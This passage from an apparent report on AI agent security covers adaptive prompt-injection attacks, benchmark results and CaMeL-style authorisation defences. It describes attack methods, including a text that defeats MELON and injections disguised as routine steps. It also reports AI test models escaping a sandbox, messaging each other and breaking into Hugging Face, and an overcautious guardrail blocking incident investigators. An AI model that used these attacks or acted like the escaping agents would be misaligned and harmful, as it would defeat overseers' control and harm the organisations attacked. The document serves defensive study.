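- A gradient attack calculates from the model's weights which changes to the text should help, much as with images.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second language model to write the texts and rewards it when they work.
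- A search attack keeps a pool of texts and has a language model produce variations on the best ones.
- Human attackers read the responses and think. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Careful wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
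| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

The original papers on most of the 12 defenses reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2 percent on a fixed set of attacks. On the same set, Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1 percent for Spotlighting, which marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text.

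Repeating the user's request fails as a defense because an attacker can present the malicious task as a step towards fulfilling it. In one successful attack, the attacker wrote that the request first needed a routine security check, which consisted of inviting a stranger to the company's chat system.

Detectors, which are smaller models trained to recognise injections, have a different weakness. Many of the successful texts contained nothing suspicious. One stated that company policy required deleting a certain file after rescheduling a meeting. A detector strict enough to stop that would also block a lot of legitimate office mail. David C similarly warns against filtering for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

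MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same outside text. If the model takes the same action both times, the action must have come from the outside text, so MELON raises an alarm. The search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about MELON. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it found texts that included an exception, saying that a model writing a summary should ignore the instructions. The bad action then appeared only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

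Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. Few real attackers would see that score, but security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and a defence that relies on secrecy then fails completely. The experiments measured whether an attack existed, not how hard it was to find, so they don't show that an ordinary criminal would have beaten MELON.

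People were better than programs at finding successful attacks. The search attack succeeded in 69 percent of a selected group of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Algorithms had done better than people against image classifiers, where they could find adversarial examples with little computation that no person would find. Text is harder for algorithms because it changes in whole tokens, and changing one word can have unpredictable effects. A well-known gradient attack on language models takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a 20-token ending.

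### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan regularly tests AI models by having people attack them. It held its first competition on indirect prompt injection at the end of 2025, with prizes of $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results in March in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over several weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts.

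One of the 41 scenarios resembled the email assistant. A user asks whether there are any urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing message. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the assistant's final answer also had to hide the harmful action. A program checked whether the model had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed it.

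Under this strict definition of success, an assistant that forwarded private mail and then mentioned it would often count as having resisted the attack. The official attack success rates therefore somewhat understate how often every model took the harmful action. The official rate was 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent, the highest, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios used for the final results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

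A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how often prompt injections succeeded against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but their attack success rates differed, with Kimi K2's at 4.8 percent. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

They also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The few that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can get past the most resistant model can therefore probably use the same attack widely. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation and offered it a fake control panel, worked with tiny changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

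Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. That bound now looks too low. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the same competition. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human participants, although people had outperformed programs as recently as October 2025.

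### What the figures from 2026 count

Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now replay successful attacks from the competition on new models and publish the results. Schneier (2026) quotes the July figures for Claude Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports a similar test with more attacks.

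| Model | Gray Swan attacks used | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July comparison | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July comparison | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July comparison | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July comparison | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks, September | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks, September | 8.5% |

The July comparison used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the September set than on the July one, so Opus 5's 2.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5 percent aren't directly comparable. If Opus 5's rate rose in the same proportion as Sol's, it would be about 2.7 percent, still well below Astra's.

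OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, measuring the share of individual queries in which the model resists the attack. For indirect attacks, this share rose from 96.23 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. Astra resisted direct attacks in 99.99 percent of queries.

The choice of model matters as well as the choice of developer. Cross reports that the smaller GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect attacks. If Astra was given the same test, Sol fails almost 14 times as often, and a company that switched its email assistant to Sol to save money would be accepting that higher failure rate.

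Anthropic has a separate test for agents that use a web browser. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 worked 3.7 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With two safeguards added, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions, no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but 129 scenarios are not many. If they were a random sample, a system that failed in 2 percent of all scenarios would still have about a 7 percent chance of passing every one.

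Newer models are not necessarily more resistant to jailbreaks. According to the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models' resistance to jailbreaks got worse, and OpenAI then changed when they refuse high-risk requests.

### One attempt or a hundred

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* works is:

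1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1 percent per attempt, this gives 14 percent over 15 attempts and 63 percent over 100.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, and attacks work 10 percent of the time in one of them and never in the other nine. The average is 1 percent per attempt. After 100 attempts in each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak scenario and failed in the rest, which gives 10 percent instead of 63. Published results show the same tendency, including those for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that Vachhani (2026), in *When Guardrails Fail*, discusses:

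| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts, if independent | Many attempts, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, 200 attempts | 17.8% | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

With extra safeguards, the last figure was 57.1 percent.

The formula therefore tends to overestimate the average risk, but a real attacker can choose which scenario to attack. In the example with ten scenarios, an attacker who knew which one was weak would succeed nearly every time.

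Attackers also succeed more often when they can respond to a refusal. Cisco tested 15 commercial models, mostly with jailbreaks, and compared single prompts with whole conversations. In conversations, the success rate rose from about 18 to 73 percent against Gemini 3 Pro, and from the low single digits to between 11 and 16 percent against Anthropic's models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The rate fell for Amazon's Nova models, so single-prompt scores don't correctly rank the models' resistance to attacks over a whole conversation.

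An outsider who sent the email assistant 100 strange messages might attract attention. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool requests, since attackers usually need practice before they succeed. But anyone can buy access to the same assistant, connect it to their own mailbox and practise there until an attack works, so the victim receives only one email. An attacker can also send one email to many companies. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, an email sent to 10,000 assistants would work on about 20 of them.

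### How far training can go

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's own results and Anthropic's have both improved a great deal since then.

At OpenAI, at least, the main reason to take the improvement seriously is how the company trains its models. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave almost no protection against new ones, and pointed to a method that had worked for images, which keeps updating the attacks as the model changes. OpenAI now does something similar with text. GPT-Red searches for injections that work on the model being trained, and the model learns to resist them while still completing the user's task. If it were trained only to resist injections, it could score perfectly by ignoring every email.

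The results on the Gray Swan attacks suggest that some of this resistance carries over to human-written attacks. OpenAI also tested its jailbreak training against attackers not used in that training, and found improvement against them too.

However, the Gray Swan benchmarks replay stored attacks, a kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticised. MetaSecAlign looked about as secure as Opus 5 does now, with a 2 percent attack success rate, until somebody designed an attack for it. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus 5, because its 2 percent allows for 15 attempts and skilled people competing for prizes wrote the stored attacks. But most of those attacks were probably not written against Opus 5, and the first competition showed that attacks found on weaker models rarely work on stronger ones. An adaptive attack would very likely have a success rate above 2 percent, but only testing would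 show how far above.

GPT-Red does adapt, so the fall from 3.77 to 0.21 percent is better evidence, but it is weakened because the same company built the attacker and trained the model to resist it. Image classifiers trained in this way became robust only to the kinds of change they had trained on, and a model trained against GPT-Red may still fail against attacks that GPT-Red doesn't try. The best check would be a new attacker from outside the company, with plenty of computing power and full knowledge of the safeguards. Gray Swan's three-week public contest, which has begun and is co-sponsored by several developers, comes closer to this than a stored benchmark does, because participants attack agents as companies sell them.

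These tests show only that most of the attempted attacks failed. They can't establish a limit like the one a certificate gives for images, which guarantees that no change below a certain size will work. Nobody knows how to define "a small change" to an email in a way that would cover what attackers do, so it isn't even clear what a useful certificate for the assistant would guarantee.

OpenAI's admission is therefore compatible with its better scores. Training has probably made the best models hard to attack by copying an injection from the internet and sending it to everybody. But a team with months to work and its own copy of the assistant to practise on needs only one message that works, and nothing published in 2026 shows that no such message exists.

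## Limiting what a deceived AI agent can do

An attacker with enough time to practise will probably find a message that fools the email assistant. Security engineers plan for this as they do for stolen passwords, by limiting the harm a fooled assistant can do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe this as treating injection as an authorisation problem. The defender asks whether the agent should be allowed to take the action, rather than whether a text looks malicious.

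### Four kinds of restriction

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it. If the assistant writes replies, it can save them as drafts for the employee to send. If it has to send mail, the company can limit it to internal addresses, or route password-reset messages to a folder the assistant can't open. Any of these limits would probably have stopped the fifth attack on the email assistant, in which an outsider told it to forward password-reset messages.

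Isolation means running the agent where it can't reach other systems. Developers usually do this with a sandbox, a walled-off virtual computer, so that a malicious attachment can damage only what is inside. A sandbox gives less protection when it lets the agent send email out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can then make the agent send confidential data in a message that looks ordinary.

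Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its origin and passes the label on to anything computed from it. An early rule, from 1977, bars a program that has read untrusted data from taking trusted actions. If applied strictly, it would stop the assistant from sending mail once it had opened a message from outside. Newer designs avoid this by labelling individual values instead of the whole agent.

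Human approval leaves the last decision to a person. For example, the assistant could ask the employee before it writes to a new address. This works best when the assistant rarely asks and the employee can tell from the question what is wrong.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines several of these restrictions. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a simple task. In a version adapted to the email assistant, the employee asks it to find Bob's address in recent messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3 pm.

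1. The planning model sees the employee's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the text to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can use tools. It fetches the messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the messages and returns an email address. A message saying "forward all password resets" may fool this model, but it has no tools to forward anything with.
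4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code written for that tool, which checks the labels and allows or blocks the action.

Using two models isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can corrupt the data without changing the plan. For example, a message might give the attacker's address as Bob's new one. The program would then run as written but send the email to the attacker. The policy check is meant to catch this.

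Suppose the policy lets the assistant email addresses that the employee typed or that are in the company directory, but requires the employee's approval for any others. It also blocks an email if the recipient isn't allowed to read the contents.

| Proposed email | Source of the address | Who may read the contents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting time to Bob | Company directory | Anyone | Sent |
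| Meeting time to "Bob's new address" | A message from outside | Anyone | Employee asked |
| Budget to a finance colleague | Company directory | Finance staff | Sent |
| Budget to a supplier | Typed by the employee | Finance staff | Blocked |

The policy doesn't depend on how a message is worded, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

An injected message can't add a step to CaMeL's plan, because the planning model finishes the plan before anyone opens the message. Parameterised queries protect databases in a similar way. The message can still change the values the plan uses, but CaMeL's policies limit what the plan can do with them.

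The guarantee assumes that the employee's request is trustworthy. If the employee pastes in a paragraph from a web page, the planning model reads anything an attacker put in it. The policies also have to be right, because the interpreter enforces them even when they are flawed.

CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks whose only result is misleading text. An email containing injected instructions could still make the assistant produce a false summary, and an employee who believed it might pay the wrong supplier.

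They also showed that information can leak from CaMeL through side channels. Suppose a plan says to fetch a web page only if a private email contains the word "yes". The website's owner can tell whether the email contains that word by whether the request arrives, even though the assistant never sent the email anywhere. Tracking such indirect effects is possible, but Narisetty and colleagues note that it makes the checking software larger and harder to verify.

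### The cost in finished tasks

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases and 97 tasks in areas such as banking and office work. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent, and no attack of the kinds it covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

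*SecureClaw* (2026) found a much larger drop in completed tasks when it ran CaMeL's published code on the same benchmark through an adapter. CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw, the rival system the paper proposes, completed 59. The adapter may be responsible for some of the difference.

*AgentDyn* (2026) introduced harder tasks, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions in the material it reads. Nearly every defence that had looked almost perfect on older benchmarks struggled. CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks, according to *AutoDojo* (2026).

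*AutoDojo* also sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. The user fully specifies 18, leaves some detail to the agent in 30, and leaves open which action to take in 12. A request such as "do what Ann asks in her email" also leaves the action open. No model can plan it without reading the email, so CaMeL has to refuse or ask the employee. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in this area, and nobody has worked out which of them an agent can do securely.

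CaMeL also takes work to set up. *AutoDojo* didn't test it on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive policies for each group of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that developers must also describe the format of every tool's output, because the planning model has to write code to handle the output before seeing any. This is a modest job that developers need to do only once per tool.

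### Newer versions

CaMeL checks each action against its policies only when the plan reaches that action. An agent might therefore analyse an alert for an hour before finding that it lacks permission for the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole plan before it starts. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, and a standard verification tool looks for a path that breaks a rule, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". If the tool finds one, the planning model receives a description of it and tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

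Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because where they click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents, which then use 1.88 times the usual number of tokens. An attacker can't change the plan but can still put a fake cookie banner on a web page, or alter the page's pixels, so that the agent clicks in the wrong place. Comparing several models' readings of the screen raised token use to 6.57 times the usual number and still did not stop the altered pixels.

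### A small adaptive test

Most of these scores come from fixed sets of attacks, which Nasr and colleagues had already shown to be a poor guide to how secure a defence is. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes this list and can extend it during a task. The attack targeted this model with text that presented the malicious action as a routine step somebody had already authorised.

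These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs:

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack may have been weak. Its mild wording was meant to fool the model that writes the list, and it probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, ignored every injection in the email and calendar tasks even without Progent, so the test provides no evidence about how well Progent would protect an email assistant. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The four researchers disclose these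 limits, but they work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own products on this approach.

They left CaMeL for later work. To get past CaMeL, an attacker would have to find a harmful action that the plan and the policies already allow, exploit a side channel, or persuade an employee to approve something. This seems harder than rewording an email until it evades a detector, but nobody has yet measured how much harder.

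### Broad tasks need broad permissions

An AI assistant needs hardly any permissions to summarise one email for an employee. If the same employee asks it to look after the inbox during a two-week holiday, it has to read everything, answer strangers, move meetings and perhaps pay an invoice. Those tasks require nearly all the permissions an attacker could want. The company can withhold some of them, but then the assistant can't do parts of the job.

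A better arrangement would give the assistant the right to pay an invoice only while it is handling that invoice. Somebody then has to decide which rights each task needs. Employees won't fill in a form for every request, and if a model decides, as in Progent, an attacker can try to fool that model. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance for AI security, one place above confidential computing. They want fine-grained permissions that an organisation can set by policy.

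Agents that delegate work to other agents need the same care, because an agent that only looks up train times shouldn't receive the delegating agent's permission to spend money. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that enforces such limits from outside the models. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a malicious tool call themselves instead of trying to fool a model into making it. This is a good way to test a defence designed on the assumption that the model will fail. In ordinary use, the system lowered task success by 8.6 percentage points.

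### Approval by habit

When the rules don't determine whether an action is safe, most designs send the user a permission request. People who see many of these requests stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests.

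Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 97 percent doesn't prove that anyone was careless. A more worrying result comes from an Anthropic experiment in which testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, according to the software blog Hyrax. The share they stopped fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

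In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most of its plans. The change looks like an improvement, but 116 dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and an attacker can write text to fool it, just as they can to fool the agent.

Users did reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, according to Hyrax, so they seem to pay attention when they have something substantial to judge. This suggests asking users less often and showing them more each time. An employee could approve the whole plan for the holiday inbox once and then hear from the assistant only about payments and new addresses. Guo and Tomlinson similarly recommend requiring a person's final approval for critical actions in a data centre, such as putting a new model into service.

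### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software and had reduced some of their safeguards. No outsider had deceived the models, but the incident is still relevant to deceived agents because the same restrictions are meant to contain an agent whether or not it has been deceived.

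OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident. The test machines had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied approved software. The models found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to get online and to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working separately. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

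Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the environment was never truly sealed because it was linked to the software service. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), she calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and contrasts them with nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. An AI company could run its most dangerous tests on systems with no such connection, but the email assistant would be useless without one.

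Messages from other agents also contributed. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't attack an outside company, and it paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did. Under rules like CaMeL's, that message would have been untrusted data, which can't authorise anything.

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand how serious this was. They had the service rebuilt, and testing resumed. By July 11, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's own alert didn't come until July 19. The company already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff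 more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its investigators had to use open-weight models for some of the analysis because the guardrails on leading closed models flagged their work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

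### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the repairs. The company strengthened its sandboxes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced programs' permanent access. It also redesigned the network so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring requires roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

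These repairs are sensible, and most are standard advice for any sensitive network. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that nobody can patch against everything a creative AI might try. Extra layers of defense and faster alerts therefore matter, because they help even when one layer fails.

### How officials responded

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Booth reports that California's and New York's new AI laws require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

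Representatives Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing on why it had not noticed the activity sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Representative Greg Casar wanted the logs, and in a letter published by his office he called the company's reply insufficient and criticised its "improper sandboxing".

One bill would require developers to build "kill switches" to shut their models down quickly, FedScoop reports. Another would require independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Audits would probably have been more useful in this case, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests but didn't know for days that it needed to. An auditor might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the tests.

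Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. Anthropic is included because it disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission says it has only requested information so far. The EU's AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks.

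### Agents as insiders

Guo and Tomlinson list AI agents among the insider threats to a data centre, alongside employees and contractors, because agents act autonomously. The comparison is useful because companies already know not to trust insiders completely. An agent should have its own account with narrow rights instead of borrowing an employee's, and the company should log what it does. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend zero trust, in which systems check every request, even one from inside the network.

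Some precautions against human insiders don't work on agents. A company can't check a model's criminal record or deter it with the threat of prison. Two-person approval is also weaker when both approvers are copies of the same model, because a single message may fool both. The second approval should come from a person or a fixed rule, or at least from a different model.

Agents are easier to supervise than employees in other ways. A company can record every action an agent takes, read whatever reasoning it writes down and stop it halfway through a task, none of which would be acceptable or even possible with most staff. For the email assistant, logging outgoing mail and limiting new recipients per day would add little burden, and the limit would apply even if someone had tricked the model.

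## The case for joining cybersecurity and AI expertise

A daily limit on new recipients is ordinary security engineering, and a company can add one to the email assistant without knowing how the model works. Recognizing that the limit is worth adding takes some knowledge of models, because an engineer who sees that a model resisted 99.79 percent of attacks might think it unnecessary. Cases like this are the usual argument for combining cybersecurity and AI expertise to secure AI systems.

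Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, make a detailed version of the argument. Most of the team is at Carnegie Mellon University, and the paper is about red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers take the easiest path through the whole system.
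2. Some weaknesses are visible only to people who know conventional security, and others only to people who know models.
3. Some attacks begin in the model and end in the surrounding software, or the other way round.
4. So if separate teams test the model and the software, some paths go untested.

### The easiest path

Attackers will exploit a weakness whether it counts as an AI problem or a software problem. The developer of postmark-mcp, a malicious email add-on, collected other people's mail with one extra line of code, without having to fool a model. The distillers who wanted Claude's abilities opened accounts instead of breaking in to steal the weights. When Anthropic made its models' reasoning harder to copy, some distillers reportedly switched to OpenAI's models.

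But the easiest path depends on the attacker. A criminal with ten years' experience of phishing will probably try phishing first, even if a prompt injection would be quicker. The premise therefore supports testing a system against particular attackers, with a stated threat model, rather than testing everything equally. Sinha and colleagues say AI red teams often skip this step. They cite criticism of jailbreak research for ignoring other ways to get the same material, such as a web search.

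### What each kind of red team misses

They base the second premise on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional red-teaming. All of the AI papers, but none of the conventional ones, described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning for weak points, or analysing or exploiting flaws in the surrounding software.

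Part of this contrast comes from how the papers are labeled. A paper usually counts as AI red-teaming because it attacks an AI component, so it is unsurprising that 99 out of 99 did. Some of the conventional teams may also have tested systems that contained no AI. The stages missing from the AI papers are better evidence, because a team can scan a server and still be doing AI red-teaming. But the review covers only published research, and a company's own red team may work differently.

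Incident responders describe similar gaps. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, participants pointed out that disconnecting one compromised machine may not stop an agent that has access to other tools and services, ExecutiveGov reports. Investigators also like to reproduce an incident, but a model may behave differently the second time. According to the workshop report, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the usual procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI. These are opinions, but each includes a specific mechanism that an engineer can check.

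The attacks on the email assistant also call for both kinds of expertise. Weight theft doesn't show in the model's answers, so detecting it takes cybersecurity skills. Finding a backdoor takes machine-learning methods like those tested in TrojAI.

### Attacks that cross from one layer to the other

The theft of encrypted reasoning in July 2026 illustrates the third premise, because the distillers got a model to reveal the text without breaking the encryption. A cryptographer examining only the encryption would have approved it, and someone testing only the model's answers might never have tried sending the model an encrypted block.

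The email assistant could have a similar weakness. An outsider's message could tell it to include an image in its summary and to put the text of the latest password-reset email into the image's web address. If the employee's mail program loads images automatically, it would then send that address, including the email's text, to the attacker's server.

An AI team that tested the assistant alone might see it write a strange link and rate this as minor, because the assistant used no tool and wrote nothing offensive. A conventional security team that tested the mail program alone would see that it loads images in the assistant's summaries, and might accept this because outsiders can't write there. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but both teams would miss that an outsider could get the assistant to write a link that the mail program then loads as an image. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on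 Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked in a similar way.

Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. CaMeL does this for agents, and its designers had to understand both information-flow tracking and how models fail.

### How the two fields differ

Putting both kinds of specialist in one room doesn't guarantee that they will agree on what they have found. The differences are roughly these:

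| | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Usual aim | Preventing harm to the organisation that owns the system | Often also preventing harm to users and the public, such as damage to mental health |
| Convincing evidence | One working attack | A success rate over many attempts, compared with other models |
| Typical flaw | A specific mistake, such as a wrong access setting | Learned behaviour that nobody can fully explain |
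| Typical repair | A small change to the code | Retraining or added safeguards, which reduce the risk without removing it |
| Tools | Well-maintained collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit | Research code that often nobody maintains |

The two fields' different standards of evidence probably cause the most trouble. If attacks on a new model succeed 2 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent, an AI researcher sees a large improvement and a security engineer sees a model that can still be breached. Both are right. Researchers need the average success rate to compare the models, because one working attack doesn't show whether the new one is better, but the average doesn't tell a security engineer whether a determined attacker will get in. Adaptive evaluation combines the two approaches by measuring the success rate of attackers who have first studied the defence.

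Disclosure habits also differ. A security researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately, gives it time to release a fix and then publishes. This works less well when there is no fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade without getting rid of them, and a developer that has released a model's weights can't recall them.

Cybersecurity has a few problems that nobody can fully patch. One is Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. Another is the protocol that routes traffic between internet providers, which is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They also suggest treating a weakness such as prompt injection as a class and each working version as a separate vulnerability, as catalogues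 of software flaws already do.

Disclosure also depends on companies paying attention to flaws found in each other's models. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Leading AI companies' terms of use often don't protect people who test models in good faith, which gives researchers a reason to stay quiet.

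### "AI is just software"

A sceptic can accept all three premises and still think that the field exaggerates the need for AI expertise. Models run on ordinary servers, and many of the worst incidents have ordinary causes. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began in a poorly isolated test environment, and most of OpenAI's fixes were standard. A company with a limited budget might do better to hire another good security engineer than an expert on backdoors.

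History offers some support for this view. Conventional red teams have already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, each of which looked new at the time. Sinha and colleagues use the same history to argue that AI testing belongs inside cybersecurity, where rules and institutions already exist. Several of them work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has a long record in conventional security, so it is not surprising that they want cybersecurity to absorb AI testing.

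The sceptic is right about what most companies should do first. A firm that only buys an email assistant can prevent a lot of harm by restricting the assistant's permissions, which takes little machine learning expertise. The objection is much weaker for the company that trains the model, because better passwords and patched servers do not protect it from 250 poisoned web pages or a paying customer who is copying the model. When NIST asked industry for advice on agents in January 2026, it took a middle position, saying that agents share the flaws of traditional software and add new ones, such as hijacking and data poisoning (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*).

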